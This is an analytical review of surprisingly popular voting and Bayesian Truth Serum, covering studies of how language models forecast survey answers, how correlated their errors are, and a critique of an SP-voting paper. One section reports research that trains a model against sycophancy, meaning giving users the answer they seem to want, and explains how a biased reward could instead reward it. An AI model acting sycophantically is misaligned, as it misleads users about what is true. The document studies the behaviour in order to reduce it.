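If all respondents predict the same yes share p, the information score is log(v/p) for yes and log((1 − v)/(1 − p)) for no. Everyone gets the same prediction score, so only their answers affect who scores higher. As under SP, yes wins if its vote share v is above p. Disagreement between predictions no longer distorts the result, but a shared error in p still can.

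People can still have a reason to answer honestly when they all make the same prediction. If everyone answering the Philadelphia question predicted the 83% yes vote that common knowledge suggests, each person would still expect to score highest by answering honestly, because they can judge from their own evidence whether the actual yes vote is likely to be above or below 83%.

The incentive to answer honestly disappears if respondents are all certain what the vote will be and predict it correctly. Honest and dishonest answers then both have an expected score of zero. Mytsyk and colleagues note that Prelec recognized a version of this problem in 2004. When respondents have good public information about how the population answers, honest and dishonest answers earn almost the same.

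A biased common prediction can make lying raise a person's expected score. On the Philadelphia question, honesty is the best strategy for both groups only if p is between about 75% and 90%. Below that range, people whose honest answer is no expect a higher score if they say yes. Above it, people whose honest answer is yes expect a higher score if they say no.

The range is narrower than the one in which the method selects the right answer. If everyone answers honestly, "no" wins whenever p is above 67%. If p were 70%, SP would select the right answer from an unpaid group. But in a group paid for their scores, a no-voter who knew that the others would predict 70% would expect to score +0.01 for saying "yes" and −0.22 for saying "no". If all the no-voters switched to "yes" for this reason, the yes vote would rise to 100%, and both SP and BTS would wrongly select Philadelphia.

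At p = 55%, the reward for saying yes is larger still, and yes scores higher than no in both worlds, so a respondent could pick the higher-scoring answer without any opinion about the capital. As more people switched to yes, its vote share and score would rise further, unless the predicted share rose too.

This can happen only if respondents know about the bias. Those who don't will answer honestly, though the payments will go to the wrong people. But respondents may learn from repeated payments which answers earn more. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants who were paid based on BTS without an explanation claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on. They learned to be more honest, but respondents paid by a biased score could learn to be less honest in the same way.

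### Training a language model with the score

Mytsyk and colleagues use BTS to reduce language models' sycophancy, their tendency to give the answer that a user seems to want. For each question, they sample 64 responses from the same model and treat each as a separate respondent. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The method doesn't require known correct answers, because the score uses only the group's answers and predictions.

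Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion. For example, the question may be whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user may say that they come from Erdenet and that Erdenet is the capital. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of "people on Earth" who would say true. The score compares this prediction with the answers in the 64 responses, not with people's answers. The researchers use the prediction about people as a stand-in for a prediction about the responses, and acknowledge that they didn't check how well this works.

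Their theory rests on three assumptions:

- the 64 responses behave like respondents who share a prior, receive independent private signals from the model's belief about the answer, and try to maximize their scores;
- each signal is informative about the signals of the others;
- sycophancy affects only the answer, so that a response repeats the user's view with some fixed probability and otherwise reports its own signal.

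Under these assumptions, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one if the group is large enough and the predictions are ideal. Ideal predictions must account for the sycophantic answers that the group will give. An honest answer is one that matches the model's own belief, so the reward would preserve the model's existing mistaken beliefs.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers reduced sycophancy by a similar amount.

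The result doesn't yet generalize well. With the same true-or-false questions, three of the four other models showed no significant improvement. The fourth, Phi-3, improved significantly under one of two prompts, but the researchers needed correct answers to choose which version to keep. They ran each experiment only once. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced SmolLM3's rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

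It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding surprisingly common answers. The prediction score doesn't depend on the response's answer, yet using it alone reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Another method, which asks for no predictions and gives a larger reward for matching a rare answer, reduced it by 15 points. With the information score alone, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything. That score has no penalty for inaccurate predictions, so nothing kept the predictions close to the group's actual answers.

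A shared prediction bias could reward sycophancy directly. Suppose half the responses correctly say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, half agree with a user who says it isn't, and every response includes a prediction that 90% of people would say it is. The correct answer gets an information score of −0.59, and the sycophantic answer gets +1.61. The prediction may be accurate for people, but it is 40 percentage points too high for the responses used to calculate the score.

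Mytsyk and colleagues expect this problem at the start of training. Their theory predicts that sycophancy will rise until the prediction score has brought the predictions closer to the group's answers. Four of the five runs that used some form of the BTS reward showed such a rise, but each setup was run only once, so the rises could have been due to chance.

One example from training shows how the correction begins. Three responses to the question about Mongolia reasoned that Ulaanbaatar was the capital but answered false. They predicted that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say true. If these three had been the whole group, they would have had the same information score, so training could not have favored a more honest answer. With the prediction score included, their totals would have been −0.77, +1.54 and −0.77. The reward would have gone to the response that expected the fewest people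 to know the capital, because its prediction was closest to the group's unanimous wrong answer.

Predicting people's answers instead of the group's can also reward correct answers. One question in the training set, about a common myth, asks whether you should tilt your head back during a nosebleed. If 70% of responses correctly say no but all of them predict that only 40% of people would, the correct answer scores +0.56 and the wrong one −0.69. A model that knows more than it expects people to know would often reward its own correct answers this way. Some of the measured improvement could come from this bias, but the researchers didn't compare the predictions with the group's answers, which would show how large the bias was.

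If predictions stay near 50%, the score would reward whichever answer most responses give. Mytsyk and colleagues calculate that if 90% of the model's belief favors the user's view, always following the user earns 0.59, while reporting the private signal earns 0.37 on average. They consider this the least harmful case because the model already agrees with the user. But if most responses agree with the user out of sycophancy, the score would reward those responses too.

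## What errors language models make when they predict others' answers

Researchers commonly get an answer distribution from a language model in one of two ways. They can ask it what share of a group would give each answer, which produces a stated forecast, or they can ask it the question many times and count the replies, which produces a sampled distribution. In a surprisingly popular vote among models, the sampled answers are the votes and the stated forecasts are the predictions. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, though many studies treat them as competing ways to simulate a survey.

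A third method is to read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options just before it writes one. These probabilities approximate how often the model would choose each option in repeated sampling if it answered without reasoning first. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares them with stated forecasts for the same group and question, and measures how often the two differ on the most likely answer.

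### Stated forecasts of people's answers

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried both main methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. With one method, the model estimated the distribution of each group's answers. With the other, it answered each question 20 times as a member of each group.

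The stated forecasts were closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Their average distance from the real distribution was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an error of nine percentage points on a two-option question. That error is smaller than the 14-point margin on the model's Philadelphia question but larger than the six-point margin in Hosseini and colleagues' example.

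On average, the stated forecasts spread answers slightly too widely, with a standard deviation 0.042 above the real one. If 80% of a group say yes to a yes-or-no question, a forecast with that error would predict about 73%. That is 22% of the way from the true share to an even split, about half the shift needed to reverse the Philadelphia result. The simulated individuals' answers varied too little. Their standard deviation was 0.423 below the real one, an error ten times as large, mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times.

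The average error in the spread was small, but the errors varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.124 and a range from −0.420 to +0.591. If the errors roughly follow a normal curve, about a third of the forecasts were too narrow. On questions with four or five options, a forecast can be too wide because it pulls the shares towards equality or because it puts too many people at both extremes.

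Using only the question's wording and the group, Gong and colleagues could predict 69% of the variation in the spread error on questions they had not used to fit their formula. The excess spread was largest for liberal groups and smallest for very conservative ones. Errors in the average opinion were harder to predict (27% of the variation) and were largest for very conservative groups. The survey came out in March 2023, before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen summaries of the results.

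Other studies also find that stated forecasts are closer to people's answers than sampled ones. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared the methods on 92 questions from three surveys about science, American public opinion and moral values. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared them using the US General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey (WVS). The studies use different measures, so the figures below can be compared only within a row.

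| Study | Measure | Stated forecasts | Sampled or single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Error in standard deviation (0 is best) | +0.042 | −0.423 |
| Kambhatla and colleagues, average of five models | Similarity to people's answers (100% is best) | 80.1% | 64.0% |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail*, GSS | Divergence from people's answers (0 is best) | 0.011–0.023 | 0.056–0.090 |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail*, WVS | Divergence from people's answers (0 is best) | 0.037–0.046 | 0.23–0.38 |

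However, OLMo-2-7B, the smallest of the five models in the second row, did worse with stated forecasts than with sampled answers on two of the three surveys.

Kambhatla and colleagues also fitted a formula for each model and survey that converts the model's predicted shares into more accurate ones. This correction would remove most of an error that a model made on every question, such as pulling its predictions towards an even split. It raised the average similarity from 64.0% to 84.6% for sampled answers, but only from 80.1% to 85.1% for stated forecasts. For Claude 3.5's stated forecasts, the rise was from 85.4% to 86.6%. Much of the remaining error in stated forecasts must therefore differ between questions or groups in ways that can't be inferred from the predicted share alone.

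Asking the same model again doesn't remove the error. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models forecast the answers to security surveys several times. Each model's forecasts stayed much the same from run to run, so their differences from the human answers were systematic rather than random.

### When forecasts miss by a wide margin

A model that is accurate on average can still make large errors on particular questions. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans, on average, rate a behavior in a given situation, such as laughing at a job interview. The ratings ran from 0 to 9 and covered 555 combinations of behavior and situation. GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in the real averages and were closer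 to them than any of the 555 participants' own ratings.

That comparison favors the model, because the participants gave their own ratings while the model predicted the average, so the study doesn't show that people would be worse at predicting the average. GPT-4.5 was still badly wrong about some ordinary behavior. It predicted an average of 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, and 7.8 for running at a football game, which people rated 4.6.

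The follow-up *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covered 90 societies, where more than 25,000 people had rated 150 such combinations. The models' predictions were too similar across societies, much as predictions under consensus compression are too similar across questions. A model that predicts Americans' answers well may therefore do worse on a group whose answers are far from typical.

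Models' forecasts of political opinion can also lean towards one answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with forecasts from nine model configurations. The forecasts came from a public dataset, for which researchers had asked models almost daily during the 2024 US election campaign to predict exit-poll answers about the candidates. The polls showed nearly equal shares with favorable and unfavorable opinions of Kamala Harris, but all nine configurations overstated the favorable share on average. The median forecast was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%.

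A pull towards an even split can't explain these errors, since the real split was already close to even. Internet access didn't correct them. For Donald Trump, the models' errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points. Their predictions for him were too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup but too high compared with the other three polls.

The size of these errors is uncertain because the models forecast an exit poll of voters, while some of the comparison polls covered all adults. Several models also refused to make election forecasts, and those that made them may have been the more overconfident ones. But all nine configurations erred in the same direction on Harris, so averaging them would not have removed the error. A shared error of 10 to 15 points is about as large as the margin on the Philadelphia question.

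### Sampled answers that agree too much

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 social dilemmas, each with two possible actions, such as an empathetic one and a detached one. They sampled 20 recommendations per dilemma from each model and had ten people choose the action they preferred. Where the ten people split evenly, the more common recommendation still made up more than 91% of a model's samples on average. When ten models from different families gave one response each, they agreed at least 83% of the time.

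Small samples explain little of this. If every response were a fair coin toss, the more common side would make up 59% of 20 responses and 62% of 10 on average. The instructions may have contributed, because they told models to commit to one action, but that wouldn't make models from different companies choose the same one.

The models' common recommendation sometimes differed from the one people preferred. Where nearly all the people agreed, even some frontier models favored the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues suspect that models share some biases, such as encouraging people to express their emotions when most would rather stay composed.

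Survey questions show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *SocioBench* (2025) compared real and simulated answers to ten questions about family and health. When people's answers clustered on a few options, most models' answers clustered even more, especially Llama-3.3-70B's. Qwen3-32B instead spread its answers too evenly.

Reasoning before answering can make the clustering worse. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that it narrowed the range of simulated survey answers, perhaps because the model's answer follows the one justification it has written. Reasoning also slightly narrowed GPT-4o-mini's stated forecasts, but those had been too wide, so their spread moved closer to the real one.

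Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. A DeepSeek model played each group member, starting with that person's initial answer. Of the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of these groups did so 85% of the time in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

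Respondents in an SP vote answer without seeing one another's replies, so one of Shao's control tests is more relevant than the main result. When the simulated members couldn't see the others' messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. Members who had started with different answers still ended up with the same one, without influencing each other.

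Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with ordinary words, so that the model could not recall the well-known solution. Nearly all the groups in reasoning mode still reached full agreement, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Combining sampled votes with stated forecasts about people can make SP behave like majority voting. Suppose 95% of a model's samples give one answer, and the model predicts on average that 70% of people would give it. The answer is 25 points more popular than predicted, so SP selects it whether or not it is correct. The forecast might be accurate for people, but the model's answers vary much less than people's do. The studies above used forecasts about people, and a better test would compare models' votes with their forecasts of other models' answers.

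### Projecting an assigned answer

The lack of variety in sampled answers also makes egocentric projection hard to measure, because measuring it requires comparing predictions from respondents who chose different answers. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave Ross and colleagues' four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and had each model play 40 students who differed in name, gender and cultural background. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 simulated students made the same choice.

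The researchers therefore told each simulated student which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table gives the projection gap, which is how many percentage points higher an option's predicted share was among students assigned to it than among students assigned to the other option. The figures for people come from the 1977 study.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | People |
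|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Let a supermarket use one's remarks in a commercial | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay or contest a traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against a space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | about 9 |

Choi and colleagues report a gap of 17.2 points for people's answers to the space story, but that appears to be Ross and colleagues' average for all four stories. Given the other three gaps in the table, an average of 17.2 implies a gap of about 9 for the space story. With that correction, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 projected about twice as much as people did on that story, instead of roughly the same amount.

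The models projected less than people did on average, with a gap of 10.6 points compared with 17.2, but their gaps ranged from 0 to 40.5 points. Some of this variation seems to come from default numbers. GPT-4 predicted 60% agreement with either vote on the space program, a gap of 20 points. Claude 3 predicted that 70% would pay the traffic fine regardless of the option assigned to it, so its gap was zero. At least 98% of each model's estimates for the first option were between 20% and 80%, which suggests that the models avoided predicting near-unanimity.

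The gap also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added an argument against the assigned choice, the gap on the supermarket story reversed for all four models, so they predicted less support for an option when it was assigned to them. Asking GPT-4 to reason first cut its gap on the space story from 20 points to 0.3. A longer procedure that also had GPT-4 review its reasoning tripled its gap on the supermarket story.

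These are old models, and an assigned choice may not affect a forecast the way the model's own answer would. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has since rebuilt the four stories, Ross and colleagues' sandwich-board questionnaire, and a set of 34 self-descriptions for simulated participants who choose for themselves. Letting participants choose is closer to the original design, but it works only if they don't all choose the same option.

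How much a model should project depends on whose answers it is predicting. Dawes's defense of projection treats a person's own answer as a random draw from the group. A model isn't a member of the public, so its answer is weaker evidence about people than a person's own answer would be, but it is strong evidence about other samples from the same model. Suppose a model's samples split 95 to 5 between two answers and, before a sample answers, either answer is equally likely to be the majority. Whichever answer the sample gives, it should then predict that 90.5% of the others will agree. By the earlier formula, the ideal gap is 81 points, far larger than any gap in the table.

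### Recognizing a minority position

SP depends on informed respondents who know that most others will disagree with them. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected data that bear on whether models can predict such disagreement. They gave 35 models 4,407 statements that people might consider common sense, and asked each model whether it agreed with the statement and whether most people would. An average of 23 people had rated each statement.

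The models' own answers matched their predictions of the majority's answer about 90% of the time. Agreement with the majority doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the models' combined score for agreeing with the majority and predicting it correctly averaged 72%, and the two parts of the score were about equal for most models.

A model that scores 72% on both parts gives a different answer from the majority on 28 of every 100 statements, but it predicts that most people disagree with it on only ten of the 100. Its two scores can be equal only if half of those ten predictions are right and half are wrong. The model therefore recognizes that it is in the minority on five of the 28 statements, or fewer than one in five.

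Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers to the two questions, whether the respondent agrees and whether most people would, differed mostly on sayings like this one.

The one-in-five figure is only a rough guide to how models would do in an SP vote. The 35 models include some very small ones, and the statements often have no correct answer. On factual questions, a model that gives a surprising correct answer may also predict that few others will give it. The yes-or-no format is also a limitation, because SP can work even if a respondent doesn't expect to be outnumbered and only predicts a smaller majority than others do.

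### How strongly models share their errors

A group of models can replace a group of people only if the models' errors differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are when they forecast events. Each model estimated the probability of the event in each of 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. They barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

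If errors in predicted vote shares had the same correlation, the earlier formula would give:

effective number for three models = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. On the Philadelphia question, with individual errors of 20 points, an unlimited number of such models would select the wrong answer about 21% of the time.

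However, 0.77 probably overstates the correlation that matters for SP. An event either happens or doesn't, so even a perfect forecast of 20% has an error of +20 or −80 points. All the models share that part of the error because they forecast the same event. A vote share in a large crowd, which is what SP asks for, has no such chance component. To see how large the effect can be, suppose every event has a 20% chance and each model's forecast misses this figure by an independent error of 20 points. The shared outcome adds a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and each model's own error adds 0.04. The measured correlation would be 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, even though the models' mistakes about the probability were unrelated.

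Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing these figures with those for language models is fair only if the human errors were also measured against yes-or-no outcomes.

The correlation also leaves out the models' average bias. All three gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7, 12 and 14 points, so an average of their forecasts would be 11 points too high.

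Numerical questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of chance outcomes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and separated each model's average error on a question from the variation between its repeated samples. This variation was practically independent across models, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme values.

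Repeated sampling removes the random part of a model's error but leaves the part it repeats on every attempt. Combining different models removes little of the rest, because their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.65, 15 models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Errors weren't noticeably more alike within a model family than between families, so choosing models from several companies might not have helped. Mistakes in the answer key would make all the models look wrong in the same direction, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

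*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to have picked the same wrong option. But this finding concerns the models' own answers. Models that give the same wrong answer could still make different errors when they predict how many others will give it.

The closest evidence about predictions of other people comes from Strimling and colleagues. They report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made correlated errors when predicting Americans' average ratings of everyday behavior, though their predictions were more accurate than most individual ratings. But an average rating doesn't determine a vote share, because two groups with the same average can split very differently.

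Direct measurements of how models' errors correlate when they predict vote shares are harder to find. Gong and colleagues tested one model, and Parikh and colleagues compared nine configurations on only two candidates. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* measured how similar the models' forecasts were to each other, but this doesn't show that they share errors, because two accurate models would also make similar forecasts. Calculating the correlation requires several models' forecasts of the same shares on many questions, along with the real shares. Kambhatla and colleagues' data include both for 15 models and 92 survey questions, so the calculation would need no new survey.

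## Tests of surprisingly popular voting with language models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested surprisingly popular (SP) voting with language models supplying both the votes and the predictions. SP did about as well as majority voting, even on questions that the majority usually got wrong, where it should have helped most. The models' predictions may have been biased, or there may have been no informed minority for SP to pick out, and the published results don't show which.

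### The test and its results

The researchers used five open models: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The yes-or-no questions came from four benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions (35 questions);
- BoolQ, which covers general knowledge (100);
- Com2Sense, which asks whether a short scenario makes sense (100);
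- Predict-the-Future, which asks about events after the models' training data ended (100).

For each question, they sampled 25 answers and 25 forecasts from each model at each of two randomness settings. They applied SP both to single-model crowds of 25 votes and to pooled crowds of 125 votes from all five models. The table gives the single-model accuracies at the more random setting, with majority voting first and SP second. The Com2Sense results exclude Gemma-3-4B.

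| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.7% / 28.7% | 61.0% / 60.1% | – | 53.8% / 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.7% / 11.2% | 79.9% / 80.0% | 38.9% / 45.0% | 49.3% / 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7% / 8.4% | 80.0% / 82.0% | 41.2% / 45.8% | 45.4% / 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% / 22.8% | 77.0% / 75.9% | 28.3% / 32.8% | 50.0% / 50.1% |
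| Qwen3-235B | 20.2% / 25.4% | 69.9% / 72.1% | 77.1% / 75.3% | 52.1% / 52.0% |

The accuracies appear to be averages over resampled sets of questions, so a difference of less than one question means little. After rounding to whole questions, SP beat majority voting in seven of the 19 comparisons, lost in six and tied in six. Three of its seven wins were on Com2Sense, where the scores look unreliable for reasons given below.

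On Predict-the-Future, both rules did about as well as tossing a coin. If the models know nothing about how an event will turn out, they vote the same way whether the answer is yes or no. The margin is then zero, so even ideal forecasts can't help.

On Humanity's Last Exam, majority voting was right 19% of the time on average, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because the exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The average model's majority got 28 questions wrong, and SP would have corrected about six of them if it had reduced errors by 21%, as it did in the 2017 human studies. But across all five models combined, SP answered about 34 questions correctly and majority voting about 33.

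Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also report that a reversed SP rule, which picks the answer SP rejects, was right on 80% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions. According to the single-model results, reversing the majority vote would have been right 81% of the time, and reversing one randomly chosen sample 80%. The forecasts therefore added nothing, and the result doesn't show that the gap between votes and forecasts reveals the truth with the opposite sign. Almost any method of reversing the models' answers works on questions selected for being answered wrongly. On BoolQ, the reversed rule would have been right only about 26% of the time.

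### Why SP followed the majority

SP overturns a majority answer only if the mean forecast of that answer's share is higher than its actual share, which is unlikely when nearly all of a model's sampled answers agree. If all 25 answers are yes, any mean forecast below 100% for yes makes it surprisingly popular. If 24 are yes, the mean forecast must exceed 96% to change the result.

The published scores fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer and SP were each right on about three of the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When two rules give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be right and the other wrong, so the majority and SP can have differed on at most six questions. Changing the randomness setting also left the majority answer the same in 97% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question.

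Denisov-Blanch and colleagues find that the models predict vote shares much better than they judge which answer is correct. Accurate forecasts shrink the margin, as in the earlier example of respondents who have seen a poll. When a vote is nearly unanimous, the errors that remain also tend to favor the majority answer, because forecasts can't exceed 100% and so are more likely to underestimate its share than overestimate it. A model could therefore forecast votes very well, and SP could still pick the same answers as a majority vote.

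However, the evidence doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate on individual questions. The study's graph of predicted and actual agreement has one point per model for each benchmark, so errors on different questions can cancel out. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on ten questions, right on seven and wrong on three, and the model always predicts 85% for the answer it prefers. Its average forecast for the correct answer is 64%, close to the average vote of 70%, even though every forecast is 15 points off. SP would follow the majority on all ten questions.

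The study also reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual vote shares. Correlation doesn't detect the errors that matter most here, because predictions pulled exactly halfway towards 50% would still correlate perfectly with the votes. To learn whether the predictions were biased, one would need the average difference between predicted and actual shares, calculated separately for questions with narrow and lopsided votes.

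### What the models were asked to predict

The forecasting prompt was "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?", but in the single-model crowds, all the votes came from the model making the forecast. The forecasts therefore described a different group from the one that voted, as did the forecasts about people in the previous section. A forecast that is accurate for language models in general can be far too low for one model's nearly unanimous answer. When it is, SP selects that answer whether or not it is correct.

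The pooled crowd is a better match, but it still contains only five models. If each model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, the vote can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. SP would overturn a 3–2 majority if the mean forecast for the majority answer were above 60%, and a 4–1 majority if it were above 80%.

Another problem is that the researchers replaced missing forecasts with 50%. This has the same effect as the uniform pull discussed earlier, with a strength equal to the fraction of forecasts that are missing. In a 3–2 vote, suppose the models' actual forecasts average 65% for the majority answer. SP would select the minority answer, because the majority's 60% vote share is below the mean forecast. If 40% of the forecasts were missing, the mean would fall to 59% and SP would select the majority answer.

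The wording of the prompt could have caused some missing values. Its first instruction was "Give just a number 0--100", but it then specified the form "YES:XX NO:XX". The program that read the replies looked for a number after the word YES or TRUE, so a reply of only "85" would have been recorded as a forecast of 50%. If this happened often, it would have brought SP closer to majority voting regardless of the forecasts the models gave.

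The models also gave their answers and forecasts in separate replies. In the human experiments, the same person gave both, so researchers could check whether people with the minority answer expected to be outnumbered. Within a single model's crowd, forecasts aren't paired with particular votes, so the study can't show whether a model that gave a rare correct answer in one sample would also have forecast that the answer would be rare. SP can work without this pairing.

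### When models overestimate what the crowd knows

A crowd can contain an informed minority and still fail because the models think the right answer is better known than it is. Suppose a large crowd of models answers the Philadelphia question and 67% wrongly say yes. The models that say no know about Harrisburg and assume that most others do too, so they predict a 35% yes vote. The models that say yes are unsure of their answer and expect many others to know better, so they predict only 65%. The mean forecast is:

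2/3 × 65% + 1/3 × 35% = 55%

Yes gets 12 points more than the mean forecast, so SP selects Philadelphia. With ideal forecasts, the mean would have been 81% and SP would have selected the correct answer. The shared error lowers the mean by 26 points, well over the 14-point gap between the Yes vote and the ideal mean. Yes and No voters both expect 65% of the crowd to agree with them, so SP gives the same result as majority voting, as in the earlier case of symmetric projection.

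Adding more models might help, but only if their forecasts are better. If some models forecast as in this example and the rest forecast ideally, and the two kinds occur in the same proportions among yes-voters and no-voters, SP selects the correct answer as long as fewer than 55% of the models overestimate the crowd.

The example is hypothetical, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't report that their models made this mistake. It would be hard to notice from accuracy alone, because SP would give the majority's wrong answer, just as it would if no model knew about Harrisburg. A researcher might then conclude that the crowd had no informed minority.

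### Biased forecasts or no informed minority

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues favor the second explanation. They argue that SP needs a stable minority of experts and that groups of language models don't reliably have one, because the models make the same mistakes. They also find that different models' outputs are correlated when the models are given random strings and asked for random-looking replies. That task has no correct answer, so the models must share some habits as well as knowledge.

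Their results show that SP gave no consistent improvement with these models, questions and prompts. From this they infer that when models' errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make answers more truthful. That conclusion is too broad, because SP was designed to correct shared mistakes, such as the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Correlated errors in the answers make SP fail only if they leave too few informed votes or come with a shared error in the forecasts that exceeds the margin.

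The individual votes and forecasts would help distinguish between the two explanations. The first step would be to count the questions on which a wrong answer won but the correct answer received some votes. If every vote was wrong, SP could not have selected the correct answer under any forecast, because an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted.

Even when some models vote for the correct answer, they may be guessing. The votes help SP only if the models would have voted differently had the tempting answer been true. A researcher could test this by comparing similar questions where the tempting answer is true with ones where it is false, such as whether Boston is the capital of Massachusetts and whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If about as many models say yes to the false statements as to the true ones, the votes contain no information for SP to recover.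 If noticeably fewer do, the votes contain some information, and SP's failure would suggest a problem with the forecasts.

Com2Sense might provide suitable questions, because its scenarios come in pairs, one that makes sense and one that doesn't. Researchers could also ask each model for its answer and forecast in the same reply, then compare the forecasts of models that were right and wrong on the same question. An informed minority should predict more disagreement than an uninformed one. If models that answer correctly usually predict that most others will agree, they may have the right knowledge but fail to predict how rare it is.

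The models' self-reported confidence would be useful here too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues find that it follows expected agreement almost as closely as it follows accuracy. Some models may be confusing their confidence in an answer with its popularity, as people can. They may also reasonably expect others to agree with answers supported by strong evidence, and the study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

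### Problems in the paper

Some of the statements and scores in the paper's February 2026 preprint are inconsistent with each other. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, may have corrected them. Its summary gives the same general conclusion, that polling more AI systems doesn't make their answers trustworthy.

According to an appendix to the preprint, SP produced large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had an expert minority, and reduced accuracy on BoolQ, where they didn't. This contradicts the main text, in which the reversed rule was right on 80% of the exam questions and SP was therefore right on only 20%. The single-model results don't support either claim, since SP's average was within half a percentage point of the majority's on both benchmarks and slightly above it on BoolQ.

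The appendix also misstates how SP works, saying that people who know the correct answer predict less support for it than people who believe the wrong one. In the 2017 model, people who know the correct answer predict more support for it. The appendix's example is consistent with the model. Informed respondents predict that 20% will correctly say Philadelphia isn't the capital, while uninformed respondents predict 5%. SP works in this example because neither group predicts more than the actual share of 20%, and the average prediction is only 8%.

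The written rule also handles ties badly. It selects the first option if that option's vote share exceeds its mean forecast, and the second option otherwise. If yes is the first option, every model votes yes, and every forecast for yes is 100%, the vote share equals the mean forecast and the rule selects no. This could matter on easy questions, where unanimous votes and forecasts are most likely.

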